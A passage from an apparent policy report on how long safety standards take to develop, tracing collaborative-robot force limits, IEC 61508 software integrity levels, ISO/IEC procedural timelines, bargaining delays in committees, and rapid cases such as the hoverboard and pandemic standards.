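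The team's proposed force limits for the back of the hand were close to ISO's: 150 N rather than 140 N for a squeeze, and 250 N rather than 280 N for a blow. The lower limit for a blow reduces the speed limit for the free hand in the example above from roughly 1.3 to 1.2 m/s.

Elsewhere the gap was much larger. ISO allows a blow of 420 N to the back or shoulder, while the new proposals were 180 N for the lower back and 100 N for the shoulder joint. Doubling the squeeze limit to get the limit for a blow also turned out to be crude, because the true ratio for blunt contact ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, depending on the part of the body.

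The pressure limits the committee had waited for may be the weaker ones. Eleven of the volunteers repeated the Mainz procedure with the same plunger. At the 90th percentile, the pressures reported from Mainz were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. On the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and the new one was 49. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reported results from 90 Korean men at 15 body sites that were much closer to the new ones. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, and the sensor film did not cover the plunger's rounded corners, so the researchers had to estimate part of the pressure. But if the newer figures are right, several of the pressure limits are too high.

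Robots that followed the 2016 text were not necessarily injuring people. The tests left no volunteer with even slight skin damage, and early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the level at which pain begins. The committee based its limits on the onset of pain, which left a margin for error before injury. That margin would cover the lower back, where ISO's limit is 2.3 times the new one, but perhaps not the shoulder joint, where it is 4.2 times the new one.

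### A provisional text that became permanent

ISO reviewed the specification in 2022 and confirmed it without changes. Zanella and colleagues report that the committee moved the contact limits into the new edition of ISO 10218-2 in 2025, again without changes. The working group had submitted its final drafts in 2022, so the new measurements probably came too late. DGUV expects the committees to consider the measurements in the next revision. For now, a full international standard contains the same limits that ISO published with a warning in 2016.

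The specification was still useful. Before 2016, engineers were required not to injure anyone but had no international numerical limits to design to. The specification gave them a method and a list of limits for different body regions, which an inspector could check with an instrument. The method does not depend on any particular number, so a committee can replace 280 N with 250 N without changing the rest of the text. Frontier AI still lacks an equivalent measurement to use in such a method.

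The committee could probably have published sooner, perhaps several years before 2016, by taking force limits from the literature and marking them as provisional. That specification would have lacked the Mainz pressure limits, and so would have protected people less from narrow tools and edges. Its force limits would have had much the same weaknesses as those ISO published. The greater danger of publishing early is that nobody revisits the numbers. The first revision of the published specification came nine years later and did not change its limits.

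ISO began that work on 23 June 2025, when it started a project on biomechanical thresholds and data, ISO 15066-1, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. If ISO's new 36-month limit applies to the project, the final vote is due by June 2028, almost nineteen years after the German insurers published their first limits. An extension would add a year.

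## How did safety-related electronics and software get a common standard?

In the 1980s, computers began to take over safety jobs in factories and chemical plants. Engineers needed rules about the chance that a program contains a dangerous mistake, but nobody knew how to measure that chance, and they could not wait for a measurement as the committee on collaborative robots could with pain. The result was IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. IEC published its seven parts between 1998 and 2000, more than a decade after the British safety regulator issued the guidelines that led to it.

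Refineries had long used computers to run their processes. Brazendale's *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995) reports that doubts about reliability kept them out of direct safety roles until shortly before then. Relief valves and electrical relays filled those roles instead. A programmable controller can check itself far more often than a technician could check it, but it can also fail in more ways than anyone can list or test. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) describes early installations with inadequate safety requirements, weak software checks, and documents that did not match the plant.

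Bloomfield and Bishop recount that a European working group had been writing guidelines on industrial computers since the late 1970s. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a small booklet in 1981 and full guidelines in 1987. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, says the response showed demand for a standard that any industry could use. Ron Bell, who headed HSE's electrical and control systems group, chaired the IEC task group that studied whether such a standard was viable. He then chaired one of the two working groups that wrote it.

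The working groups had to deal with two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out. Systematic failures come from human mistakes in specifying, designing or maintaining a system, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes a systematic failure in a chemical reactor whose control computer was working but had been given the wrong specification. When a fault occurred, the program left every setting as it was and sounded an alarm. It was also supposed to increase the cooling water just after adding a catalyst. One day a fault occurred between those two steps, so the cooling stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through the relief valve.

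HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents and traced 15 to the specification, seven to later changes and only five to design and implementation. Brazendale warns that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions, but says studies of software development suggest a similar pattern.

### From a tolerable accident rate to an integrity level

Under IEC 61508, engineers first consider the equipment without any protection. They list the hazardous events, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and compare the resulting risk with the tolerable level. The standard does not set that level, because it depends on national law. The engineers then divide the necessary risk reduction among relief valves, barriers and electronic systems. The share assigned to an electronic system determines its safety integrity level, or SIL.

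Each level has two failure-rate bands. According to HSE, one applies to systems that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to systems that act more often or all the time.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
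| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The default reliability in the 2011 robot standard matches the hourly band for SIL 2.

An exercise in The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* shows the calculation. The tolerable risk of a death is 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000 years. A failure of the process has a chance of ½ × ⅕, or 0.1, of leading to a death. The tolerable rate of unprotected failures is therefore

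10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ a year.

The process actually fails 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The protection system may therefore fail on no more than

10⁻⁴ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻³

of the occasions when the plant needs it. That is one in 500, which falls in SIL 2. If ten such risks threatened the same people, engineers would divide the tolerable risk by ten. The target would become one in 5,000, and the system would need SIL 3.

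For hardware, an engineer can show that a design meets such a target. Suppose the protection system is a single valve that sticks, on average, once in 250 years, and a technician tests it every year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is out of action for half a year in every 250 years, or 1/500 of the time. The 250-year figure can come from maintenance records, since a thousand such valves would produce about four failures a year.

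If the parts are not good enough, the engineer can add a second channel, more self-checks or more frequent tests. In the 1995 draft, a single controller with thorough self-checks could meet SIL 2 with a full test every six months, while two controllers in parallel with no self-checks needed one every two months.

### What testing can show about software

Software does not wear out. It fails when certain inputs trigger a mistake already in the program. An engineer could still estimate its reliability by running it for a long time and counting the failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long this would take.

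They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, typical of the demands on aircraft controls. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If testers run n copies until they have seen r failures, replacing each copy that fails, the expected length of the test is

D = μr / n.

Testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one fails would still take 114 years. A reliable estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take longer. Butler and Finelli say that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

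They also considered fixing each mistake as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd mistake alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The quickest of the six programs in the experiment needed 45,000 years.

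Lower targets are much easier to test. If a program fails on a proportion p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true proportion is no higher than p, testers need about 3/p tests without a failure. For the chemical process above, that means 1,500 simulated emergencies, which a laboratory could run. But the tests have to resemble real emergencies, and testers have to start again after any change to the program.

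By the same rule, a system must run for about 300,000 hours without failure to reach the least strict end of the hourly band for SIL 1. That takes 34 years on one machine or four months on a hundred. Reaching the same end of the SIL 4 band takes 34,000 years on one machine. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

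### Methods in place of a measured rate

There was no widely accepted way to quantify software failure, so the committee prescribed how to develop the software instead. Part 3 of the standard lists techniques and how strongly each is recommended at each SIL. In the extract from the 1995 draft that Brazendale reproduces, the committee recommends coding standards at SIL 1 and highly recommends them from SIL 2 upwards. Formal methods, in which engineers describe a program mathematically so they can prove things about it, are recommended at SILs 2 and 3 and highly recommended only at SIL 4.

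The committee placed these lists within a "safety lifecycle", a sequence of tasks from the first concept to dismantling the plant. At each stage someone has to check the work against the previous stage. A separate assessor then judges the safety of the result, and for the highest levels this may have to be an outside organisation. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety related systems* (1998), Part 5 of the standard, also bars engineers from claiming better than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, for a single system.

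Critics object that SIL 3 now stands for both a failure rate and a list of methods, with little evidence to connect them. A firm may follow every recommendation for SIL 3 and still have a program that fails once in fifty demands, because the methods describe the firm's work rather than the program's behaviour. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who examined the field in *Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), later called the standard "illogical, unscientific, and irredeemable" on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ashmore (2014) adds in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in only some cases, so a general standard is unlikely to require measurement, and a firm that merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

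*Collected stopgap measures* (Squair, 2018) reproduces a message from the same discussion by Peter Ladkin, who sat on a German working group for the standard and partly disagreed with Thomas. Ladkin had published many criticisms of the standard, but he thought it had worked fairly well for sensors, railway axle counters and similar equipment. He wrote that no general rule had previously required manufacturers to analyse the risks or show that random failures were rare enough. Bill Black, a British committee member, had told him that the world was much better off with a standard, despite its faults, than without one.

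The reactor accident supports another part of the defence, the case for the lifecycle. The program did what its specification said, so it would have passed a test against that specification. Only working through each possible fault at each stage of the process, as the standard requires, would have revealed the problem. The accident does little to support the lists of programming techniques, whose effect on failure rates remains the weak point of the defence.

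### Eight years between the draft and the standard

Most of the standard's ideas were in place early. *An overview of IEC draft standard* (Bell and Smith, 1990) describes a draft that included integrity levels and the safety lifecycle by June 1990. Judging by the titles, the draft's scope had grown by 1992 from programmable electronics to all electrical and electronic safety systems.

In July 1995 IEC sent all seven parts to its national committees. Brazendale expected four of them to appear in late 1996 and the other three in late 1997. The first four came out in 1998 and the rest in 2000, so both groups were at least about two years late. European adoption took longer still. *EN 61508-1* (2001) records that CENELEC approved Part 1 unchanged in July 2001 and gave national bodies until August 2002 to adopt it.

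Wilson of HSE and Black of BP described the drafts in 1997 and said that most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk and different relations between companies and regulators. Each industry had its own practice, and owners of existing plants feared having to rebuild them.

Some countries thought safety management was outside the group's remit, so the group reworded several paragraphs and retitled the section "Management of Functional Safety". Others said the same of hazard analysis. The group kept the requirement to identify hazards but left the method open, and allowed people to describe risk in words or numbers. Some read the rules on relief valves and other non-electrical protection as instrument engineers telling other engineers how to do their jobs, so the group made clear it was offering only a framework. Readers also thought they would have to produce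 a mass of new documents. The group had already tried to explain that it only wanted the information, and eventually deleted every document title from the text.

The group also had technical disputes. Controller designs varied so much that members could not agree on how reliable each type was, and some vendors claimed very thorough self-checks without any real evidence. The group agreed on methods for working out reliability and left users to apply them.

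Much of this agreement came from careful wording and optional annexes, but these also let two companies follow the text in quite different ways. Wilson and Black warn that the options are not all equal, and that some may not satisfy the law in every country.

People began using drafts before the final text was published. Standards Australia's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic systems* (1992) reproduced an IEC draft as an interim national standard, six years before IEC published Part 1. In Germany, the testing organisation TÜV was certifying controllers against a national draft. Brazendale also reported that new projects were increasingly using the principles of the IEC draft. The drafts came early enough for these users, although their contents could still change.

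### Revising a standard that people already use

The first revision of IEC 61508 was under way by 2005, and *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) discussed the issues it raised. In *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008), Bell expected the revision to be finished by early 2010. He said his team had to balance each technical improvement against its effect on existing users. The IEC published the revised standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), at the end of April 2010.

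The third edition has taken much longer. According to IEC (2026), the vote on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. Publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, almost 17 years after the second edition. Among other changes, the new text clarifies the difference between the SIL that a safety function needs and the "systematic capability" that a component's development methods have achieved. This partly addresses the complaint that one label covers two things, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

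Ladkin's experience shows how slowly an addition to a standard can progress. In January 2010 he gave the German working group his proposals on the software part, when most members opposed any use of formal methods. The group agreed on a proposal by October 2016, it reached IEC in March 2018, and an international project followed that year. Squair also reproduces Ladkin's account of how the British committee rejected Thomas's comments on the software part as "out of scope", which Ladkin thought was wrong. Ladkin is a frustrated participant, and the committees' side is missing. But his dates suggest that people who spot a weakness in a finished standard may need most of a decade to get work on it started.

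### What later committees could borrow

The IEC intended the general standard to be a base for industry-specific ones. Later committees could adopt its lifecycle, vocabulary and safety integrity levels, and debate only what was specific to their industry.

| Standard | Work began | First published | Time taken | Later editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general | After the 1987 guidelines; draft by 1990 | 1998 to 2000 | 11 to 13 years from the guidelines | 2010; third expected in 2027 |
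| IEC 61511, process industry | About 1995 | 2003 | About 8 years | 2016 |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | About 2005 | 2011 | About 6 years | 2018 |

Experts from 13 countries began the process-industry version while the general standard was still in draft. They kept its structure but changed the terminology to suit their readers. They also had to decide whether the standard should cover damage to the environment and to the plant itself, and when an ordinary control system should count as a safety system. Meanwhile, the Americans finished their own standard for the sector in 1996. Gruhn reports that they adopted the international one in 2004 with one added clause, and the 2016 edition without changes.

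Carmakers needed larger changes to the common standard. A chemical plant often has a separate protection system that acts only when something goes wrong, while a car's brakes and steering are in use all the time and a driver may be able to correct a fault. ISO 26262 therefore has its own safety levels, from A to D. Engineers choose one by judging how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and whether the driver could keep control.

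The times in the table get shorter, as they would if a shared base saved work. Three cases cannot prove that it did, because the later committees also had narrower scopes and more experience with computers. Even with the shared base, a sector version took six to eight years.

### Machine learning

In 1995 Brazendale named expert systems, the artificial intelligence of the day, among the technologies the committee should bring into the framework next. The third edition of Part 1 now clarifies how AI fits into its scope, but it adds few requirements for AI and mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere.

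ISO and IEC published such guidance in 2024 as a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards to Class I. They cannot fully apply those standards to Class II, but they can find other methods that give enough confidence. They know of no such methods for Class III. A technical report cannot set requirements, so ISO and IEC planned a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed it. The car industry has its own document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800.

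Machine learning undermines the compromise behind IEC 61508. The prescribed methods assume that people write down what a program must do and then write code that a reviewer can trace back to each requirement. Suppose a camera system has to stop a robot whenever a person comes near. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like, and no line of code in a trained network corresponds to "recognise someone kneeling behind a pallet". The arithmetic on testing applies to the network as it does to ordinary software, so a committee cannot fall back on measuring the failure rate. It has to decide which methods of data selection, training and testing are good enough for each SIL, with less experience to go on than the committee of the 1990s had for conventional code.

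Engineers can avoid the problem when a simple device can detect the danger. A light curtain stops the robot whatever the network outputs, and they can work out the curtain's SIL in the usual way. This works for hazards that can be detected by measuring distance, temperature or pressure. It is much harder to apply to an AI system whose harmful output is advice or code, because no simple sensor can distinguish a dangerous answer from a useful one.

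## What takes the time when a committee writes a safety standard?

The time from the start of work to a standard in use has four parts. Evidence time is how long people need to learn enough to write a requirement, either by measuring something or by finding a workable method. Agreement time is how long they need to settle differences that the evidence leaves open. Procedure time covers votes, comment periods, editing, translation, legal checks and publication. Adoption time runs from publication until companies can rely on the standard, which may require a national edition or citation under EU law.

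These parts often overlap. For example, the experts on collaborative robots were drafting while the University of Mainz was still measuring pain. It makes sense to count those months as time spent on evidence, because the committee had chosen to wait for the measurements.

### The least time the rules allow

ISO and IEC fix the length of most votes and comment periods. Adding these up gives the time a standard would need even if every expert agreed from the first day. The table shows, in weeks, the periods that ISO/IEC have applied since 5 October 2026, for a project that passes through each stage once. It excludes the time to write the first draft.

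| Step | Shortest | Default | Slowest allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the proposal | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Comments on the committee draft | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Compiling comments and preparing the draft standard | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Vote on the draft standard | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Preparing the final text | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sending out the final draft | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Vote on the final draft | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Corrections and publication | 6 | 6 | 6 |
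| Total | 26 | 44 | 100 |

The shortest route, with no committee draft and no final vote, takes six months. The default route takes about ten months if the secretariat and the ISO or IEC office deal with each text immediately. If they use all the time they are allowed, and national bodies get the longest comment period, it takes 23 months.

The rules for these stages include no separate period for translation, so translators must work within the time for preparing each text. In an earlier edition of the rules, ISO/IEC asked committees to write the French and English versions side by side to avoid delays later.

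Disagreement adds rounds of drafting and comment. If a meeting does not settle a committee draft, the committee has up to 12 weeks to send out a new one. National bodies then get at least eight weeks to comment, and the secretariat has four more weeks to compile the comments. One extra round can take 24 weeks, plus the wait for the next meeting.

ISO committees used to choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project, but ISO has replaced the tracks with a single 36-month limit. Even the 18-month track left eight to ten months for drafting after the default periods, and ISO's usual figure of three years from proposal to publication leaves more than two years.

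Within the new limit, the experts have between 21 and 31 months to write and argue, depending on how quickly the offices work. The whole project can take longer, because a committee may first study a subject for up to 24 months as a "preliminary work item" and may later get the one-year extension. A project could therefore meet every deadline and still take more than six and a half years. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree, also does not count toward the limit.

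Actual projects have often taken far longer than the procedure requires. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites two IEC annual reports. The IEC's average development time was 87 months in 1991, while today's default periods total about ten months. In 1999 the IEC said it had developed a fifth of its standards in less than three years. Comparable averages for recent years are hard to find.

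### Part-time experts

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their standards. The experts' employers cover their salaries and travel, and most have other work. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 2002 estimate that a medium or large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it joins.

The experts are also spread thinly. ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology, which includes AI, has more than 4,500 experts and more than 500 standards in development (*JTC 1 Business Plan 2025*, ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), or about nine experts per standard if each works on only one. The industrial robot group was larger, but it met fewer than three times a year between 2001 and 2010, so if a question needed four meetings to settle, it took more than a year.

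Uneven attendance adds to the delay, because people who missed a discussion may reopen it. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC rules said that national bodies should make their positions clear early. It described substantial comments first raised at a meeting as counter-productive, because other delegations have no chance to consult at home. Under the same rules, a persistently inactive national body could lose its participating membership and become an observer. Nobody seems to have measured how many months absences add.

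### Waiting for the other side to give up

Experts also come to the group with interests to protect. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), from the board that oversees the technical work, states that ISO assumes they will do so and does not treat it as a conflict of interest if they act in the spirit of building consensus.

When two companies have invested in rival designs, each may prefer to wait for the other to give up. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of a committee on ultra-wideband, a type of short-range radio. It disbanded after three years because two factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree.

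Their model treats such a contest as a war of attrition. Two companies each propose a design, and only one can become the standard. Each company knows the quality of its own design but not of its rival's. They cannot pay each other or combine the designs. Both would rather have either design than no standard, and neither earns anything until one concedes. If a design of quality q wins, its owner receives Wq and the other company receives Lq, where W is larger than L. The measure of vested interest is

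v = (W − L) / L.

If winning and losing paid the same, v would be zero and nobody would have a reason to hold out.

A company with a poor design gives up sooner. Winning would bring it little, because its own design is worth little, and it may well do better under its rival's. A company with a good design gains more from winning and so waits longer. In equilibrium, the owner of a design of quality q concedes at time

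t(q) = (v/r) × ln(μ / K(q)).

Here r is the rate at which companies discount future income, μ is the average quality of designs, and K(q) is the part of μ that comes from designs better than q. As q rises, K(q) falls and the wait gets longer. The better design therefore always wins, and the delay reveals which one it is.

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula becomes

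t(q) = −(v/r) × ln(1 − q²).

Suppose the winner earns 50 per cent more than the loser, so that v is 0.5, and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The owner of a design of quality 0.5 then concedes after about 17 months, and the owner of a design of quality 0.8 concedes after just over five years. A contest between these two designs therefore ends in 17 months and produces a much better standard than a coin toss might have picked, but a contest between designs of quality 0.8 and 0.9 lasts more than five years for a small improvement.

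Reducing vested interest shortens the wait without changing the winner. In the example, halving v halves every delay. Committees can reduce vested interest by starting before companies have products to defend, by requiring patent holders to license their technology on reasonable terms, or by including both designs in the standard as options, as one committee did with rival protocols for PC modems. But early standards can misjudge what people will need. The designers of the internet's original address system, for example, provided too few addresses. And when a standard includes options, products built to different ones may not work together.

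A neutral participant can also end the contest, even without knowing which design is better. Farrell and Simcoe show that this person should let the companies wait for a while and then toss a coin. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

G(q) > (1 + v)q,

where q is the lowest quality still in the contest and G(q) is the average quality of designs at least that good. In the example, this holds until q reaches 0.5, which happens after 17 months. Any design worse than average has dropped out by then. The contest between 0.8 and 0.9 now ends after 17 months instead of five years, with an even chance that the slightly worse design wins.

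In practice, the neutral party might be members who have no stake in the outcome and hold the deciding votes, or a customer large enough to choose for everyone. A government agency could also play this role by promising to accept whatever the industry agrees on by a set date, and to choose for itself if there is no agreement by then.

Meeting more often helps with technical work, but it does not remove the delay caused by companies holding out for their own designs. That delay occurs in the model even though the companies negotiate all the time. More rival proposals lengthen it, because everyone has to wait until the owner of the second-best design gives up.

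### Evidence from internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tests whether commercial interests slow a committee down. It uses the public records of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and covers 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. In those years the IETF changed from a small community of academic and government researchers into a place where companies fought over products.

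Simcoe measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, which is the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses (mostly .com or .net) during the year before a draft appeared.

Comparing commercial groups with other groups could mislead, because commercial groups might also have harder technical problems or slower chairs. Simcoe therefore compared proposed standards with the IETF's informational and experimental papers, which go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but are not endorsed as standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these papers. The papers took 595 days on average, and proposed standards took 774.

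As the commercial share rose, standards slowed down relative to these papers. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days, so the rise of about 30 points over the period added about eight months to a typical standard. The effect was largest for standards close to users' applications, where companies were introducing new products fastest.

The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and to 4.2 days in an analysis of standards alone. It rises to 12.3 days after a correction for authors who may have moved a contested draft out of the standards process. For that correction, Simcoe counted formal words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version as a sign of whether the authors had originally wanted a standard.

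This is good evidence that commercial conflict caused some of the delay, but how much is less certain. Companies were not assigned to working groups at random, and commercial groups may have taken on standards that were harder to write in some way that did not affect their other papers. The result also does not show that the committees were fighting a war of attrition in the strict sense, because Simcoe's model predicts the same slowdown when companies make concessions and improve their designs while they negotiate. Some of the extra months may have produced better standards.

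### Where safety committees differ

Farrell and Simcoe wrote mainly about compatibility standards, and several of their assumptions fit safety standards poorly. One is that every party prefers any standard to none. A manufacturer whose machine would fail a new safety test may be happy to have no standard, or to keep the old one. Such a company benefits from the delay itself, so its willingness to wait is not evidence of the quality of its proposal.

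Safety committees can also compromise more easily. The robot committee could settle on a failure rate that let designers leave out a second channel, whereas companies with two incompatible plugs have no middle option. The IEC 61508 group dealt with many objections by rewording the text or moving methods into optional annexes.

The model also assumes that each side knows how good its own proposal is. In 2010 nobody knew how much pressure hurts on each part of the body, so the companies could not have revealed the right limit by waiting. A coin toss would be a poor way to choose the limit, because a wrong one could injure people. A neutral chair could still toss a coin for harmless choices, such as between two equally safe test layouts.

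The people who bear the risk are often absent from the committee. Farrell and Simcoe judge outcomes by what the participating companies receive. With a safety standard, much of the harm from delay may fall on workers or bystanders, so companies can hold out for longer than would be best for everyone. A large company with a worse proposal may also outlast a small one that needs a standard urgently.

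The model fits best where a safety rule would favour one company's existing product over another's and the committee cannot split the difference.

### Three standards, divided into four parts

The dates for the robot and electronics standards allow a rough division.

| Part | ISO 10218, 2025 edition | ISO/TS 15066 | IEC 61508, first edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Little | A little over 4 years | About 3 years, to find a method |
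| Agreement | About 5 years, including votes on two drafts | Most of 14 months | 8 to 10 years, together with procedure |
| Procedure | At least 28 months of legal review and final votes | The rest of those 14 months | Included above |
| Adoption | 19 months to EU citation | No citation to wait for | About 4 years from Part 1 to the European deadline |

The revision of ISO 10218 needed few new measurements, and the five years spent reaching agreement include about one year lost to the pandemic. The 28 months of procedure began in late September 2022, when the group was still waiting for a European legal consultant. ISO's default periods account for only a few of those months. Some of that time went to technical work, because the group had to answer the consultant's comments.

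The 14 months for ISO/TS 15066 followed the Mainz team's final report. The committee still had to use its judgement to choose limits from the data, because the measurements alone could not determine them.

The hard technical step in writing IEC 61508 came early, between the British guidelines of 1987 and the draft of June 1990. Most of the next eight to ten years went into fitting one method to many industries and legal systems. Votes and comment periods took some of that time, but the records do not show exactly how much.

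### What money, rules and bargaining can shorten

The IEC's experience in the early 1990s suggests that better administration speeds up approval and publication more than it speeds up technical work. In its 1994 annual report, which Farrell and Simcoe quote, the IEC said it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 per cent, while the time for preparing and developing the technical content had stayed "substantially the same".

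More money and staff can shorten the time that work spends waiting for someone to do it. In the slowest route through the ISO and IEC rules, 48 of the 100 weeks are for secretariats and offices to compile comments and prepare texts. More editors could reduce that time, and more consultants could start legal reviews sooner. ISO/IEC JTC 1 says time could also be saved in the publication process. Online tools may help too. ISO reports that by June 2026 committees were drafting 2,270 projects, or 47 per cent of those active, on a shared platform where experts can comment while the text is being written. ISO gives no figure for the time saved.

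Funding can also speed up research, as long as someone knows what to measure. The second German study of pain limits ran in five phases because its funding arrived irregularly. Paid drafters would also depend less on meetings to make progress, but they could not make rival companies agree.

Rules determine how many votes there are, how long each lasts, when legal review happens, and whether each country must adopt a standard separately. Shortening the votes saves little time. The current ISO/IEC rules give ISO members six weeks for the final vote, down from eight in the earlier edition. Changing the order of the steps could save more time where a whole committee is waiting for one reviewer.

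A deadline can pressure the parties, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. ISO and IEC now cancel a late project, whereas the neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's model chooses a winner. Cancellation suits anyone who wanted no standard, and the others can propose the same project again. The deadline is more useful when it leads a committee to narrow the scope or publish a technical specification.

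Other delays last until people learn something or make concessions. A committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which companies will have to redesign their products. It may also need a method that doesn't exist yet. More staff in 1995 could have sent out the drafts of IEC 61508 sooner, but they could not have told the group how to measure the failure rate of software at the highest integrity levels. Engineers still have no practical way to do this.

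## Which safety standards were written in months, and what made that possible?

The standards for robots and safety-related electronics took five to thirteen years. A few other safety documents came into use two months to two years after work on them began. Most had not yet become full consensus standards by then, and some never did.

### Scooter fires and a regulator's letter

Hoverboards (two-wheeled self-balancing scooters) began to catch fire in late 2015. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received reports of 52 fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016. The fires destroyed two homes and a car.

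Engineers at UL bought about half a dozen hoverboards and took them apart. Many carried counterfeit UL marks, and the boxes typically did not name a manufacturer, according to Teschler, an editor at a trade magazine for electronics engineers. The engineers already knew why lithium batteries burn and how to build safer ones. They took most of the construction rules for the new standard, UL 2272, from UL 2271, an existing standard for the batteries of light electric vehicles, and extended them to the rest of the electrical system. The new standard did not cover injuries from falls. UL was accepting hoverboards for testing against it by 2 February 2016, according to FSRI's *UL Hoverboard Fire Demonstration*.

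This version was an "outline of investigation", UL's own requirements for certifying a product. No committee had voted on it, and UL earned fees from the certification. Manufacturers, suppliers and regulators did not discuss the provisions together until March. Robert Bigler, who ran a Californian hoverboard company, had feared rules that would kill the product, but told Teschler that "the standard got edited as we spoke". He thought the many small factories in Asia would struggle more because they lacked the connections to get certified. They were his competitors, but he was probably right that they had little say.

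Before that meeting, on 18 February, Howell (2016), the CPSC's acting head of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers that his staff considered any hoverboard that did not meet UL 2272 defective. They might seize such products at the border or seek a recall. American law also obliges retailers to report dangerous defects, so a shop with non-compliant stock now had a legal problem too. ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016) reported that no hoverboard on the market met the requirements at that point. UL certified the first one on 10 May. In July, ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016).

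The consensus edition followed on 21 November 2016. UL's *Personal e-Mobility* (2016) says that UL's technical panel approved it for the United States and Canada and extended it to cover other small electric vehicles. Enforcement normally increases only when an outline becomes a standard, as US Lighting Trends' *UL 8801* explains for a later UL document. For hoverboards, the CPSC enforced the outline nine months before the standard existed. It also had to keep up the pressure, and Kaye (2018) repeated the threat on its behalf two years later.

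### A pandemic guide with its text already written

In May 2020 BSI, the British national standards body, published guidelines on working safely during the COVID-19 pandemic. It revised them in July and August. Other countries began to use them, and BSI offered the August version to ISO as the starting text for an international document. Experts from 26 countries turned it into ISO/PAS 45005 in three months, and BSI (2020) announced the result on 15 December.

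BSI compares those three months with the three years that an international standard usually takes. The comparison makes the project look somewhat more impressive than it was, because BSI had been working on the text since at least May and the committee was writing a PAS, which needs less agreement. BSI also ran the committee's secretariat, so it had an interest in presenting the project favorably.

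The content also made agreement easier. ISO's *Occupational health and safety management* (2020) calls its guidance generic and says it complements what governments had already published. It covers topics such as shared workspaces, face coverings, deliveries and working from home, and leaves infection control in hospitals to the health authorities. It gives employers recommendations but sets no limits, such as a maximum number of people in a room.

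Experts from 26 countries drafted the document, while the committee that approved it had 80 member countries, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO develops new pandemic worker safety standards in record time* (2021). Most members therefore commented or voted on a text that others had written. A month before publication, the European Trade Union Confederation was still promising to take part in such work so that the results would "fully consider the rights and interest of all workers" (*Health and safety at work during a pandemic*, 2020). It is unclear whether unions were heard less than usual.

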